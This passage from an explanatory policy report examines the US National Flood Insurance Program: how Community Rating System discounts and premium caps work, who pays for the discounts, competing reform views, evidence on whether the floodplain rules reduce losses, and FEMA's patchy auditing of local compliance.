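Easier measures can also change a town's class. The first three rows, all public information measures, add up to 480 points. Without them, the town would have 2,100 points and fall to Class 6, and the same owner would pay $64 more a year.

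### Why many owners do not get the whole discount

The $322 saving applies to a policyholder who already pays the full-risk premium. Many policyholders pay less than the full-risk premium because the law caps yearly increases. According to FEMA's *Community Rating System Discount* (2024), policies that benefit from these caps may receive only part of the community's discount, or none. If the cap saves an owner more than the discount would, FEMA applies the cap instead.

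An owner in the example town might pay $689, the median premium in December 2022, for a policy with a full-risk premium of $1,288. The cap already saves this owner $599, so the $322 discount makes no difference at first. With increases of 18% a year, the premium rises to $813 and then $959, with or without the discount. The third increase would have raised it to $1,132, but the discount limits it to $966. The discount saves the full $322 a year only from the fourth increase, when the premium would otherwise have reached $1,288.

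This delay weakens local politicians' incentive to adopt stricter ordinances. A council that does so will hear builders' objections immediately, but residents whose premiums are far below the full-risk rate may see no benefit for several years. The problem should shrink as more policies reach their full-risk premiums.

Before October 2021, the full scale of discounts applied only to buildings inside the special flood hazard area. Under Risk Rating 2.0, FEMA applies it throughout a participating community. Owners outside that area can therefore benefit from the community's rating even though many of its building rules do not apply to them.

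A building with a known violation of the local floodplain rules does not receive the discount. Unlike the probation surcharge, this exclusion affects only that building. The owner also stays insured, which would not be the case under a section 1316 refusal of coverage. To regain the discount, the owner must convince local officials that the building complies. Those officials or the state then help remove it from FEMA's list of violations.

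The exclusion works only if someone has found and recorded the violation. A house that officials wrongly approved and nobody has checked since gets the same discount as one built to the correct height.

### Who pays for the discounts

FEMA covers the discounts through higher premiums, not from its own budget. FEMA officials told GAO that they set full-risk premiums so that the total collected in each state after discounts matches the full risk of all policies in that state. FEMA must therefore charge more before the discount than it would if there were no discounts. Policyholders in communities without a discount pay that higher price, and so fund much of the savings in other communities.

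A simplified example shows how much the discounts raise premiums before the discount is applied. Suppose every policy in a state costs the NFIP $1,000 a year in expected claims and expenses, whatever the community's rating, and there are no caps on premium increases. Some policies are in Class 5 communities, which get 25% off, and the rest are in communities with no discount. If *s* is the share of policies with the discount, the premium before the discount must be $1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.25*s*) for total premiums to cover total costs.

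| Share of policies in Class 5 communities | Premium without the discount | Premium with the discount |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | — |
| 50% | $1,143 | $857 |
| 70% | $1,212 | $909 |
| 100% | — | $1,000 |

When half the policies get the 25% Class 5 discount, their owners pay 14% less than it costs to insure them, and everyone else pays 14% more. When 70% get it, their owners pay 9% less than cost and the rest pay 21% more. If every community reaches Class 5, all owners see a 25% discount on their bills but pay what they would have paid without the system.

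The $322 in the worked example is therefore a saving from a price that already includes some of the cost of the discounts. The owner would save less than that compared with a program that had no discounts. How much less depends on how many other policyholders in the state get discounts and how large those discounts are.

As more of a state's communities earn discounts, premiums rise for owners in the rest, which gives those owners a reason to push their councils to join. Owners cannot join on their own, so a homeowner in an unrated town who has raised a house well above the required height still helps pay for the discount on an old ground-level house in a Class 5 town.

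## Three views of whether the conditions work

Few people in the debate over the NFIP defend its conditions as they stand. Floodplain managers want stricter rules and more money to enforce them. Skeptics doubt that local governments comply, whatever the rules require. Free-market groups and a presidential review council would rely more on prices and private insurers and less on local governments' promises.

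### Keep the conditions but strengthen them

The main defender of the conditions is ASFPM, whose members include many of the officials who carry them out. ASFPM says the NFIP has four equally essential parts: flood maps, insurance, building rules, and work to protect existing buildings. Berginnis (2021), the association's executive director, told the Senate Banking Committee that more than 22,000 communities had adopted flood standards because of the program, far more than have building or zoning codes. Berginnis put the flood losses avoided at $2.45 billion a year.

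On this view, the bargain of 1968 was sound, but FEMA asks for too little in return. In their *Petition Requesting That The Federal Emergency Management Agency Amend Its Regulations* (2021), the Natural Resources Defense Council (an environmental group) and ASFPM asked FEMA to rewrite its minimum standards, which it had not comprehensively revised since the early 1970s. They said the program had done "nearly nothing to guide development away" from flood-prone places.

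The petitioners' legal argument is based on the National Flood Insurance Act, which directs FEMA to write standards that limit floodplain development and reduce flood damage "to the maximum extent feasible". They reasoned that a stricter standard must be feasible if communities already enforce it, and about 15,000 communities already required new buildings to stand higher than the federal minimum. Indiana, Montana, New York and Wisconsin required at least two feet above the base flood elevation statewide. Teams that FEMA sent to study the damage from Hurricanes Ivan, Ike, Sandy, Irma and Harvey had all recommended extra height. FEMA also gives communities credit in the Community Rating System for measures that it declines to require.

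The petitioners also argued that extra height pays for itself. They cited a 2019 study by the National Institute of Building Sciences, which estimated that building houses at least a foot above the base flood elevation, as the main model building codes specify, saves $6 for every extra dollar spent. The return shrinks as houses go higher. In Allen County, Indiana, raising new houses from two to three feet above that level saved about $6 per dollar, while raising them from four to five feet saved $1.85.

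The table compares the petition's main requests with the present rules.

| Subject | Federal rule now | What the petition requested |
|---|---|---|
| New home in a river floodplain | Lowest floor at the base flood elevation | 2 feet higher |
| New building on a coast exposed to large waves | Lowest beam at the base flood elevation | 4 feet higher |
| Rise in the base flood that development may cause | Up to 1 foot | None |
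| Hospitals, emergency centers and similar critical buildings | Same flood level as ordinary buildings | Outside land with a 0.2% annual chance of flooding where feasible; otherwise protected above that flood's level |
| Flood maps | Mostly past climate data and existing development | An added advisory layer showing future flood hazards |
| Insurance money for bringing a damaged house up to current rules | Up to $30,000 | Up to $60,000, with optional cover to $100,000 |

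On the riverside lot with a base flood elevation of 13 feet, the floor of a new house would have to be at 15 feet. The ban on any rise would also protect neighbors who had already built at 13 feet.

FEMA started work on new standards in response to the petition. ASFPM's *What the FEMA Review Council Report Gets Right — and Wrong* mentions a rumor that the agency canceled that work in 2025.

Better standards would still need people to map floodplains and check on communities. In *Testimony of the Association of State Floodplain Managers*, Berginnis (2025) asked Congress for $400 million for flood mapping in fiscal year 2027, noting that FEMA had mapped only a third of the country's streams and coasts. Berginnis also requested adequate NFIP staff and timely money for the Community Assistance Program, which pays states to help FEMA oversee local floodplain rules. In March 2026 the association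 reported that states were still waiting to be paid for October to December work under that program. Annual recertifications and verification visits stopped after FEMA canceled the Community Rating System contract. Floodplain managers see weak oversight as a sign that Washington has neglected the program, and they want it properly funded.

This camp also values the premium discounts. In the Environmental Defense Fund's *FEMA's Community Rating System is Crucial in Mitigating Flood Damages* (2023), Jesse Gourevitch, lead author of a study of flood claims, calls the rating system "an effective model" for other federal programs that pay communities to prepare for climate change. His co-author Nicholas Pinter agrees that it reduces risk but objects to charging policyholders in other communities for the discounts. ASFPM wants the system to keep rewarding broad local programs, including outreach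 and planning, whose effect on any one building is hard to measure.

### The conditions exist mainly on paper

A floodplain ordinance prevents damage only if a local official is willing to refuse a permit or order a correction. Skeptics argue that officials rarely gain by doing either, because enforcing the rules angers residents, and the NFIP pays for much of the damage when officials don't enforce them. A council that rejects a waterfront project also gives up the property taxes it would bring, and if the council approves the project, residents may have little reason to complain.

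FEMA could correct this from outside, but it has reasons to hesitate. The $50 probation surcharge is too small to worry most councils, and suspension takes insurance away from residents who obeyed the rules. It is therefore easier to keep negotiating, as FEMA did for three years in Moffett, Oklahoma. Local officials who expect that much patience can adopt an excellent ordinance and enforce it only when convenient.

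This argument also casts doubt on the petition. If FEMA required homes to stand two feet higher, raising a substantially damaged house would cost more, so a finding of 49% damage would be worth more to its owner. Extra insurance money for raising houses would offset some of that temptation, but a stricter rule could still lead to more evasion. More staff would help less in towns that prefer not to find violations than in towns that want to find them but can't keep up with the work.

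The rating system may have the same problem, even though communities choose to join it. Jon Nelson, then a doctoral student at Brown University, argued in 2021 that the discounts mainly reward what communities had already done. For example, a town that has kept a park beside its river for decades can earn points for open space without protecting any more land. Its residents then pay less for insurance even though their flood risk hasn't changed.

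Nelson thinks the discounts depend mostly on a community's administrative capacity. An application takes a lot of paperwork, which a large city can give to its planners and a small, wealthy town can give to a consultant. "You either need to be big or you need to be rich," Nelson says in Scientific American's *Cities 'Game' Federal Program Meant to Reduce Flood Risk*. Nelson bases the argument on interviews with local officials in Rhode Island and calls the system in effect a subsidy to better-off communities. The same article cites a 2016 analysis by the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School that found most communities took up only the fairly easy activities.

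Nelson likes many of the ideas in the rating system's manual, but he would have FEMA offer technical help to carry them out instead of discounts. He does not accuse communities of breaking the minimum standards. His criticism still resembles the one about enforcement, because in both cases FEMA sees mainly documents, and a town can produce an ordinance, a certificate or an application without changing how it builds.

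### Charge each building for its risk

Some of the planners Nelson interviewed had deliberately stayed out of the rating system because they thought discounts "distort the price signal of flood risk". Advocates of risk-based insurance go further and argue that if premiums match the danger, owners have a reason to avoid or reduce it whatever their local government does. If someone builds on the riverside lot with the floor at 11 feet instead of 13, an insurer that knows the floor height can charge for the extra risk every year, even if the town never notices the violation. An owner who builds at 16 feet can pay less even if the town hasn't joined the rating system.

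Private insurers would also risk their own money, and they can refuse a building that FEMA would have to insure. In National Taxpayers Union's *Private Market Reforms to Flood Insurance Market Can Protect Taxpayers* (2026), several free-market groups made the case to Congress for private flood insurance, arguing that artificially low premiums hide the danger from owners and leave taxpayers with the debt. Insurers abandoned flood coverage in the 1920s partly because they could not estimate the risk well, but they now have laser surveys of the ground and detailed flood models. They can also pass on some of their largest losses through reinsurance and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster occurs.

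The groups would help poorer households through means-tested aid, paid separately so that the premium still reflects the full risk. They accept a limited federal role in floodplain management as long as the government sells flood insurance. Meanwhile, they want communities to improve their ratings and want FEMA to base those ratings on modern data about the risk to taxpayers.

The most influential recent proposal comes from the FEMA Review Council, which President Trump created in January 2025. In its final report, published on May 7, 2026, the council calls for "a strategic shift toward a primary role for the private market" (quoted in IA Magazine's *FEMA Review Council Releases Report to Reform Agency*). The Congressional Research Service sets out the details.

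The Review Council would keep Risk Rating 2.0 pricing and work with Congress to help selected homeowners afford their premiums. It makes no recommendation on premium increases, including how quickly owners who now pay less than the full-risk price should reach it.

On privatization, it proposes a gradual, voluntary "take-out" program in which FEMA would transfer some policies to qualified private insurers where those insurers have room for them. The Review Council points to Florida, where the state-run property insurer has moved policies to private companies, though for hazards other than flooding. ICMA, an association of city and county managers, describes the ultimate goal as moving most flood coverage to the private market.

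The Review Council also wants FEMA to consider an online marketplace for federal and private policies. Customers using it might have to choose an approved private policy if it cost no more than 10% above the full-risk premium. For a house with the 2022 median full-risk premium of $1,288, that limit would be about $1,417. An owner who pays $689 because yearly increases are capped might then have to pay more than twice as much. The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear how FEMA could require anyone to switch.

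The Review Council would bring floodplain standards into line with updated maps and reform the rating system to promote local responsibility for reducing flood risk. ASFPM fears that this reform would reward only measures that reduce the calculated insurance risk of individual buildings. The Review Council also supports stronger building and land-use rules, but it wants states and local governments to set them. Unlike the petition, it does not ask FEMA to raise the federal minimum.

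The Review Council does not propose to abolish the rule that ties federal insurance to local enforcement, but the rule would lose force as policies moved to private insurers. A household with private insurance could keep it if FEMA suspended the town, although the limits on federally backed mortgages and disaster aid would still apply. ICMA notes that community discounts would not automatically carry over to private policies. FEMA would also collect less from the fee on federal policies that pays for flood maps and floodplain management, and the Review Council does not say how to replace the money.

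Some private insurers doubt they could take over so much of the market. Robert Gordon of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association told a Senate committee in 2025 that private companies would have to charge far more than the NFIP does. He called the program's support for maps, building codes and floodplain management "something the private sector could never replace". Critics also expect companies to insure the safer houses and leave the NFIP with the riskiest ones, which could make its finances worse.

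Accurate prices and local conditions can be used together. ASFPM supports Risk Rating 2.0 and also wants stricter building rules. The Flood Resilience Caucus (2026), a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives, defends the local standards and discounts but wants to scrap the Risk Rating 2.0 model, which it blames for rising premiums and falling participation. GAO criticizes how FEMA sets the discounts but does not propose ending the conditions.

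People who would rely mainly on prices still have to address harm to neighbors. Fill on one lot can push floodwater onto the next, and the builder's premium does not reflect that damage. Premiums also have no effect on owners who don't buy insurance. Building rules can address both problems if someone enforces them.

### Four questions that divide the views

Much of the disagreement is over four factual questions. One is whether the building rules and discounts reduce flood losses, or whether the communities with low losses would have had them anyway. Another is whether FEMA finds out when communities break the rules. In requesting staff and money, ASFPM assumes that better-funded oversight would find violations, while skeptics expect local officials to hide many of them.

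The accuracy of the discounts matters most to those who favor risk-based prices. If a community's policies carry a 25% discount but its flood risk is only 5% lower, its residents pay too little and policyholders elsewhere make up the difference. Finally, unless FEMA penalizes the communities it catches in ways that local officials take seriously, more audits could uncover more violations without reducing the number of unsafe houses.

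## Do the building rules and the discounts reduce flood losses?

The minimum standards and the rating system need separate tests. More than 22,000 communities have adopted the minimum standards, so there are few flood-prone places without them to use as a comparison. Many communities are outside the rating system, but the 7% inside it chose to join, and they differ from the others in ways that also affect flood losses.

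### What the building rules did in Florida

Comparing insurance claims on houses built before and after a town adopted the building rules is the simplest test of the rules, but it would not isolate their effect because the houses differ in more than floor height. Builders may have used the driest sites first. For decades the NFIP also charged owners of older houses less, so the people who insured older houses probably differed from those who insured newer ones.

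In *The Effects of Floodplain Regulation on Housing Markets*, Ostriker and Russo (2022) avoided this problem by comparing land on either side of the line where regulation begins. Two neighboring lots in Florida may have nearly the same flood risk and be equally close to the beach, while the flood zone rules apply to only one. If construction changes sharply at the line, the rules are the likely cause. Ostriker and Russo also tracked construction before and after the rules took effect.

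They found that the rules reduced new construction in high-risk areas and increased the share of new houses that were elevated. In an article for the London School of Economics, they estimated that new floodplain development fell by almost one fifth over 40 years. They built these effects into a model of where people choose to live and how much housing builders supply. In the model, the rules cut expected flood damage by 60%. A quarter of that reduction came from people building elsewhere, and the rest presumably from elevating houses.

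This suggests that officials enforce the rules to a meaningful extent, at least in Florida. Ostriker and Russo looked at what people built, and an ordinance that officials ignored would not have led people to raise their floors.

The 60% figure is harder to interpret because it is a model's estimate of expected damage, not a count of claims. The flood zone boundary also determines who must buy insurance, so the purchase rule may explain some of the drop in building. Florida is also unusual in that 47% of its communities were in the rating system, compared with 3% in Alabama and 9% in Mississippi (Frimpong, Petrolia and colleagues, 2019, *Flood Insurance and Claims*). Many Florida towns therefore had a reason to exceed the federal minimum, and their stricter rules may account for part of the 60%.

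The maps may also have become less reliable. *The Shape of Regulation* (Ostriker and Russo, 2025) examined 40 years of Florida flood maps and found that the outlines of regulated zones grew more irregular, mainly in heavily developed areas. The changes were unrelated to changes in flood risk from adaptation. Owners and local officials may have persuaded FEMA to leave particular properties out of the zones. If so, the rules miss some buildings that need them. Comparing properties on either side of the newer lines would also be less reliable, because those just outside might be the ones whose owners pushed hardest to stay out.

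The Florida work does not show whether cheap insurance draws people onto the floodplain, as Gilbert White's task force feared. Owners on both sides of the line can buy a federal policy, so comparing the two sides cannot show how the insurance itself affected building. A better test would use differences in when communities joined the program. In the early years, a community had to wait for federal officials to map its flood hazard, so some joined later than others for reasons that may have had little to do with how fast they were growing.

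Gourevitch and Pinter (2022) have a similar worry about the rating system, because its discounts make it cheaper to live in a floodplain. They suggest that FEMA consider giving the discount money to local governments instead and requiring them to spend it on flood protection.

### How much lower claims are in rated communities

Estimates of the rating system's effect on claims range from nothing detectable to a reduction of more than 40%. The largest comes from Highfield and Brody of Texas A&M University, who used propensity score matching. In this method, researchers estimate how likely each community is to join the system, based on facts such as its income and flood risk, then pair each community that joined with one that was about as likely to join but did not. Highfield and Brody found that claims across the country were 41.6% lower on average in rated communities, according to InsuranceNewsNet's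 *Studies from Texas A&M University Update Current Data on Disaster Risk Reduction* (2017).

Gourevitch and Pinter (2023), in *Federal incentives for community-level climate adaptation*, also used national data, covering 1998 to 2020. They found that rated communities had lower claims and that the percentage reduction was roughly proportional to the discount. In their preliminary analysis a year earlier, they estimated that claims in Class 7, which carries a 15% discount, were 18% lower than in unrated communities. That reduction is less than half of Highfield and Brody's average, even though most rated communities are in or near Class 7.

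Gourevitch and Pinter also looked at which activities had earned communities their points. In the 2023 study, activities that FEMA classes as flood damage reduction were associated with claims 20% to 30% lower. The preliminary analysis had traced the largest reductions to two of these: buying out or relocating buildings in the floodplain, and raising or floodproofing buildings. Many other activities had no visible effect on claims, and some seemed to increase them.

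The estimates from Alabama and Mississippi are much smaller. Frimpong and colleagues studied 626 communities there from 1998 to 2014. Claims in Class 5 communities were 5.8% lower than in unrated ones, and Classes 6 to 9 had no statistically significant effect. But the Class 5 result depends on a handful of towns, which supplied only about 12 of the 1,724 yearly observations with any claims.

The 5.8% figure may also understate the reduction in claims. Frimpong and colleagues estimate that a Class 5 community has $125,000 less in claims a year, and they divide this by $2.1 million, the average for years in which a community had claims. But the $125,000 appears to be an average over all the years in which a community had policies, and four-fifths of those years had no claims. The average over all those years is about $430,000, which would make the reduction 29%. With so few observations, neither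 percentage is reliable.

A year earlier, three of the same researchers had used a different method. In *Does the Community Rating System Work?*, Frimpong, Petrolia and Harri (2018) matched each rated community in the two states with three similar unrated ones and followed all of them for 16 years. Claims were lower in rated communities, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. In *Assessing community flood adaptation capacity to reduce flood losses*, Cano Pecharroman (2023) also combined matching with a comparison of losses over time, and found mixed evidence that joining reduced them.

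### Why the estimates differ so much

Some of the gap comes from what researchers count as a loss. An early study of 54 coastal Florida counties by Brody and co-authors used a broader measure of flood damage than insurance claims, as Frimpong and colleagues note. Its results imply that damage in Class 5 was 58% below the average. Michel-Kerjan and Kousky used insurance data for the same state and found claims only 7% to 9% lower in Class 5, with no significant effect in the classes below it.

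A few disasters also dominate the claims. In the Alabama and Mississippi data, one community had $374 million of claims in a single year, about a tenth of the total for both states over 17 years. An estimate can depend heavily on which towns a hurricane hit. Frimpong and colleagues suggest that a storm as severe as Katrina may overwhelm whatever protection a town has built. By contrast, Gourevitch and Pinter estimated from national data that the savings from the rating system exceeded the discounts only in the few years with the worst floods, including 2005, 2012 and 2017.

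Flood insurance claims depend on how many people are insured as well as how much damage a flood does. Borsky and Hennighausen (2020), in *Public flood risk mitigation and the homeowner's insurance demand response*, tracked 1,232 rated communities from 2008 to 2017. More residents bought insurance when their community did more to inform them about floods, but fewer bought it when the community did more to reduce the hazard.

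Suppose a town has 1,000 policies and annual claims average $1,000 per policy, or $1 million in total. The town then joins the rating system at Class 9. The number of policies rises by 29%, as Frimpong and colleagues estimate for that class, and new flood measures cut the average claim by 10%. Total claims rise to $1.16 million. A researcher who looked only at the total would conclude that joining had made flood damage worse. Both Frimpong papers adjust for the amount of insurance in each community, but growth in the number of policies may explain why some activities seem to increase claims in Gourevitch and Pinter's results.

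Rated communities also earn their points in very different ways. In Borsky and Hennighausen's sample, the average community had 1,422 points in 2017. Only 51 came from buying out or relocating buildings and 14 from raising or floodproofing them, although a community could earn thousands of points for either. The average community earned 113 of the 140 points available for answering questions about flood maps. If few communities take the measures that prevent damage, the average reduction in losses across all rated communities will be small, and it will vary with the communities in the sample.

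This could also explain why Frimpong and colleagues found an effect only in Class 5. They cite earlier researchers who argued that towns choose whatever gets them to the next discount, whether or not it prevents much damage. If so, towns would use up the easy points in the lower classes and have to do more serious work to reach Class 5.

Even the results for buyouts and raised buildings leave some doubt about the discount's effect. Removing a house from the floodplain ends its flood claims, but FEMA also pays for this kind of work through separate grants, so a town might have done it without the discount.

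### The towns that join are different

Gourevitch and Pinter found that rated communities were on average more populous, wealthier and better educated than unrated ones. A wealthy town with a large planning department may have good drains and strict inspectors whether or not it joins the rating system. If its claims are low, a researcher who simply compares rated and unrated towns would credit the rating system for the planning department's work, a problem called selection.

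Selection can also make the program look worse than it is. According to *The distributional impact of FEMA's community rating system*, underlying flood risk is the strongest predictor of how much a community saves on premiums. Places that frequently flood have the most to save, and they would have high claims even if the program reduced their losses.

Matching deals with both problems only as far as researchers can measure the differences. In Alabama and Mississippi, Frimpong and colleagues found that claims were about seven times as high in coastal communities as in inland ones. Their matching made the groups more alike in income, education and elevation, but did little to reduce the difference in how much of their land was in zones exposed to coastal waves. When exposure matters that much, a modest mismatch could hide a 10% effect of the rating system or create a false one.

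Some differences between communities do not appear in the data. ICMA's *Be prepared* describes a survey of 386 municipalities, which found that those whose governments learn from experience and plan ahead were more likely to exceed federal minimums. Census tables do not record how well a local government learns, so two towns that look identical to a researcher may differ in this important trait. Frimpong and colleagues acknowledge that their methods cannot correct for this. They looked for an outside factor that would lead a community to join without affecting insurance purchases, but found none that was good enough.

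Following the same communities over time removes more of the problem. A town that has always been wealthy and on high ground had those advantages both before and after it joined, so they don't explain a change in its claims. Other things that changed at about the time it joined could still explain it, such as a new flood manager, a stricter state building code or a recent flood.

Recent floods seriously complicate estimates of whether the rules and discounts reduce losses. Liao, Sølvsten and Whitlock (2024), in *Community Responses to Flooding in Risk Mitigation Actions*, studied communities' scores from 1998 to 2019 and found that they rose significantly after floods.

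Suppose a town has a 10% chance each year of a flood that causes $5 million in claims, and no claims otherwise. It floods and joins the rating system the following year. Its claims averaged $1 million a year over the five years ending with the flood. Over the next five years they will more likely than not be zero, even if the town does nothing new. A researcher can correct for this by comparing the town with unrated towns that had equally bad floods, but comparing it with unrated towns in general would not work.

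The table sets the estimates beside the kind of comparison behind each.

| Study | Comparison | Claims or losses in rated communities |
|---|---|---|
| Highfield and Brody | Rated communities with similar unrated ones, nationwide | 41.6% lower on average |
| Gourevitch and Pinter | Communities nationwide, with data over 22 years | Lower, roughly in proportion to the discount |
| Frimpong and colleagues, 2019 | Rated communities with unrated ones in two states, adjusting for flood risk and income | 5.8% lower in Class 5; no clear effect in Classes 6 to 9 |
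| Frimpong and colleagues, 2018 | Changes over time in matched communities in the same states | No clear effect |
| Cano Pecharroman | Changes in communities that joined, against matched ones | Mixed |

The largest estimate comes from comparing different communities with each other, while the studies that combined matching with changes over time found little or no clear effect. This pattern would be expected if many towns had their safeguards in place before they joined. But it is weak evidence for that explanation, because few towns joined in some of the data. In Alabama and Mississippi, the number of rated communities rose by only about 19 between 1998 and 2014, and Katrina struck during that period, so a study of those states could easily have missed a real reduction of 10%.

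### What Nelson heard from planners in Rhode Island

Jon Nelson, who defended a dissertation on FEMA and sea-level rise in coastal New England at Brown University in July 2021, asked local officials why they had joined the discount program. Scientific American reports that the discounts did not lead the Rhode Island planners to join. Residents did not know the discounts existed, so they did not press for membership either.

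Nelson also found that rated towns were no more likely than unrated ones to take steps such as buying open space to absorb floodwater. "Maybe they did great things prior to applying," Nelson said, but there was no sign that the program was changing their behavior.

Nelson could be right about this even if claims are lower in rated towns. A riverside park built before the rating system keeps water away from houses with or without the discount, so anyone comparing towns would wrongly credit the system with the park's protection.

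However, a few planners told Nelson that they used the rating system as leverage against developers, turning down projects on the grounds that residents would lose their discount if the town allowed building in the floodplain. Turning down these projects avoids future flood losses, but it would slow the growth of claims over time rather than cause a drop when the town joined. Most of the statistical studies would have trouble detecting that effect.

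Interviews in one small state cannot show how much damage floods did, or what happens in Miami, New Orleans or Houston, where many more people hold policies and a discount is worth far more in total. Planners may also forget or play down how discounts influenced council decisions made years earlier. The statistical studies use claims data from many more places, but those data do not show why a council acted.

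Some of the measures in the rating system probably reduce flood losses, especially buyouts and raised buildings. The evidence that discounts lead towns to take those measures is much weaker.

### Tests that would help settle the question

Comparing towns just above and just below a class threshold is one way to avoid selection bias. A town with 2,480 points and a town with 2,520 have done about the same amount of flood work, but the first gets a 20% discount and the second gets 25%. If chance decided which side of the threshold each town fell on, researchers could compare how many residents later bought insurance, how much was built, and whether the council kept adding flood measures.

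Comparing towns just above and just below a threshold would show the effect of a larger discount, but not of the flood measures, which would be nearly the same in both groups. Towns also may not land above or below a threshold by chance, because they know where the thresholds are, and one with a capable flood manager can find the last 20 points it needs. Researchers would have to check whether scores bunch just above the thresholds.

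There are also few communities to compare. Borsky and Hennighausen count 204 communities in Class 6 and 110 in Class 5 in 2017. If their scores were spread evenly, only about 30 would be within 50 points of the cutoff between the two classes, and many of those would go years without a serious flood.

FEMA's changes to the scoring could provide a better test. In 2013 the agency changed how many points each activity could earn. A community moved to the new scale only at its next regular verification or when it changed class, so 23% of the communities in Borsky and Hennighausen's sample were on the new scale in 2015 and 59% in 2017. The timing of a regular verification depends on when the community first applied, which may have been decades ago. If the new scale moved a town into a different class before the town had changed its flood measures, its later behavior would be better evidence of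 the discount's effect than the behavior of a town that had improved its class by doing more.

The freeboard requirement of 2021 could help in the same way. Class 8 towns had nothing new to adopt if their state's building code already required the extra foot, while other Class 8 towns had to raise their standards or eventually fall back to Class 9. Researchers could compare the two groups to see how many towns adopted freeboard to keep the Class 8 discount, and whether their new houses then suffered less flood damage.

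The most convincing evidence would come from an experiment. Many small towns stay out because they lack staff, and Nelson has suggested that FEMA give communities technical help. FEMA could invite small towns to apply for help with joining and choose among them by lottery. The towns that won and those that lost would then be alike on average in wealth, flood risk, quality of government and traits that nobody can measure. Researchers could begin by comparing how high the new houses stand and how much floodplain land each town has kept open, without waiting decades for enough floods.

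## Does FEMA find out when communities break the rules?

Ostriker and Russo's work in Florida suggests that local officials enforce the building rules often enough to change what people build. It does not identify the towns that neglect the rules. FEMA relies on compliance audits to find those towns.

### How auditors checked a community

Until recently, FEMA checked communities in two ways. A community assistance contact was usually a phone call about known problems. A community assistance visit was the full audit, and GAO describes how it worked.

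Before visiting, the auditor read about the community and its history with the program. The visit usually lasted one to seven days. The auditor toured the floodplain and noted new buildings, major repairs and large developments that might divert floodwater. The auditor also met local officials and reviewed their files. The tour let the auditor pick a building seen from the street and ask for its papers.

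Suppose the auditor saw a new house on the riverside lot, where the base flood elevation is 13 feet. The file should have held a permit and an elevation certificate. The house passed if the certificate showed the lowest floor at 13 feet or higher, but was a violation if it showed the floor at 11 feet. If the certificate was missing, someone would have to measure the floor to find out its height. FEMA treats a missing certificate as a deficiency, meaning a fault in how the community runs its program.

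The auditor had 30 days to enter the findings in FEMA's database, the Community Information System, and then worked with the community to correct any problems. The record was supposed to stay open until the community had resolved them all. If the community did not, FEMA could begin sanctions.

State employees did most of this work. In Florida and Texas, FEMA's regional staff made about 20% of visits, and state specialists and others made the rest. In 2019, FEMA had about 120 specialists nationwide and its grants paid for another 130 in the states, or roughly one specialist for every 90 communities.

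### How often auditors came

GAO analyzed FEMA's records of visits in Florida and Texas from January 2008 to July 2019. It chose those states because their residents held almost half of all NFIP policies. For most of that time, FEMA aimed to visit each high-risk community every five years. It classed communities as high-risk based on factors including their size, number of policies and number of buildings with past flood damage.

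| | Florida | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk communities | 156 | 177 |
| Share of these visited every five years | 13% | 5% |
| Share of these never visited in the period | 13% | 31% |
| Share of all visit records left open for three years or more | 29% | 23% |

Most high-risk communities had at least one visit in those eleven and a half years, but a community visited only once a decade can approve many houses between visits.

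FEMA told GAO that it often had to move auditors to disaster recovery. If so, auditors were scarcest after big floods, when local officials were deciding which houses were substantially damaged. FEMA also said it generally had less trouble in states with fewer communities, so the Florida and Texas figures may not hold elsewhere.

Audit coverage nationwide was not much better. Reuters reported in December 2017 that only 23% of participating communities had been audited in the eight years ending in 2016. Some of the rest had little flood risk or new building and may not have needed a visit, but in 13 states no auditor visited even the community that FEMA ranked as the state's riskiest. One of those communities was Houston, which had gone at least eight years without an audit when Hurricane Harvey struck.

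In 2019 FEMA dropped the five-year goal and began testing a new tool for choosing communities. The tool considers flood risk, the opportunity to improve, and the community's interest in improving. FEMA also gives priority to communities that want to join the Community Rating System. A town that ignores the rules is unlikely to ask for help with them, so this is an odd way to look for violations, though it may be a sensible way to hand out advice.

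### What FEMA's records left out

About a third of the visit records that GAO examined had stayed open for a year or longer. FEMA's headquarters could not say whether these communities had unresolved violations or auditors had forgotten to close the records. Staff turnover might explain some cases, because the person responsible for closing a record had sometimes left. GAO also assumed a closing date for 166 Florida records that had none, so the durations are partly estimates.

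At least some of the delays were real. Reuters found 119 communities with serious violations that had been unresolved for three years or more as of January 2017. But FEMA could not tell from its own database which communities had these violations and which just had sloppy paperwork.

FEMA knew even less about substantial damage. GAO asked how many assessments local officials had made in Texas after Harvey and in Florida after Hurricane Irma, both in 2017. FEMA headquarters had to ask its regional offices, which took several months. In August 2019, regional staff said they would need another 12 to 24 months to count the substantially damaged buildings in Texas. They could estimate only that communities had made 27,000 assessments with FEMA's help, which left out communities that had not asked for help.

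The Florida data were better. FEMA had helped with 20,206 assessments or trained the officials who made them. By December 2019 it knew of about 2,232 buildings that officials had declared substantially damaged, and 86% of those met the rules.

That 86% is encouraging, but it covers only the buildings that officials declared, so it leaves out a house that should have been assessed at 55% but was assessed at 49%.

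FEMA could look for such houses because it knew how much it had paid on each claim. One group of local officials told GAO that the NFIP had paid out more than their community's estimate of the insured homes' value, which suggested that they had missed some substantial damage. Other officials could not get the claims data, or did not know whether they were allowed to have it. FEMA cited privacy law, and it regarded the damage assessments as the communities' property. As a result, nobody routinely compared FEMA's claims data with the communities' assessments.

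### How many buildings break the rules

Nobody has a reliable count of violations. The best-known estimate comes from *Cities Widely Ignore Federal Flood Protection Rules, With Few Penalties*, published by The New York Times in April 2020. Naomi Kalman of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues analyzed FEMA's data for the newspaper and found up to 112,480 buildings that were built after the rules took effect but had floors below the required height.

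Those buildings had 249,049 policies, or about 5% of the program's total. (A block of condominiums can have many policies.) Their owners filed 29,639 claims between 2009 and 2018, and FEMA paid them more than $1 billion. That is about $100 million a year, compared with the $4.6 billion a year the program now collects.

The building count overstates the number of violations. FEMA said some buildings were probably on the list by mistake, though it did not know which ones or how many. An inspector may have recorded a floor as lower than it is. FEMA may have redrawn the map to put a house in the flood zone after it was built. A town may have granted a lawful variance.

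The $1 billion also overstates the cost of breaking the rules, because a deep enough flood would have damaged many of these houses even if they had been built at the correct height. FEMA pointed out that it charged their owners higher premiums.

In other ways the list is too short, since it covers only insured buildings. Reuters described a house in Patton Village, Texas, that its owner built in a floodway in 1985. The village should have required proof of the floor's height and an engineering study, but had no record of either. Harvey flooded the house, and the owner received $15,000 in federal disaster aid. He or she had no flood insurance, so a house like that would not appear in FEMA's policy data. A count of low floors in newer buildings also leaves out illegal fill and older houses that the owners should have raised after substantial damage.

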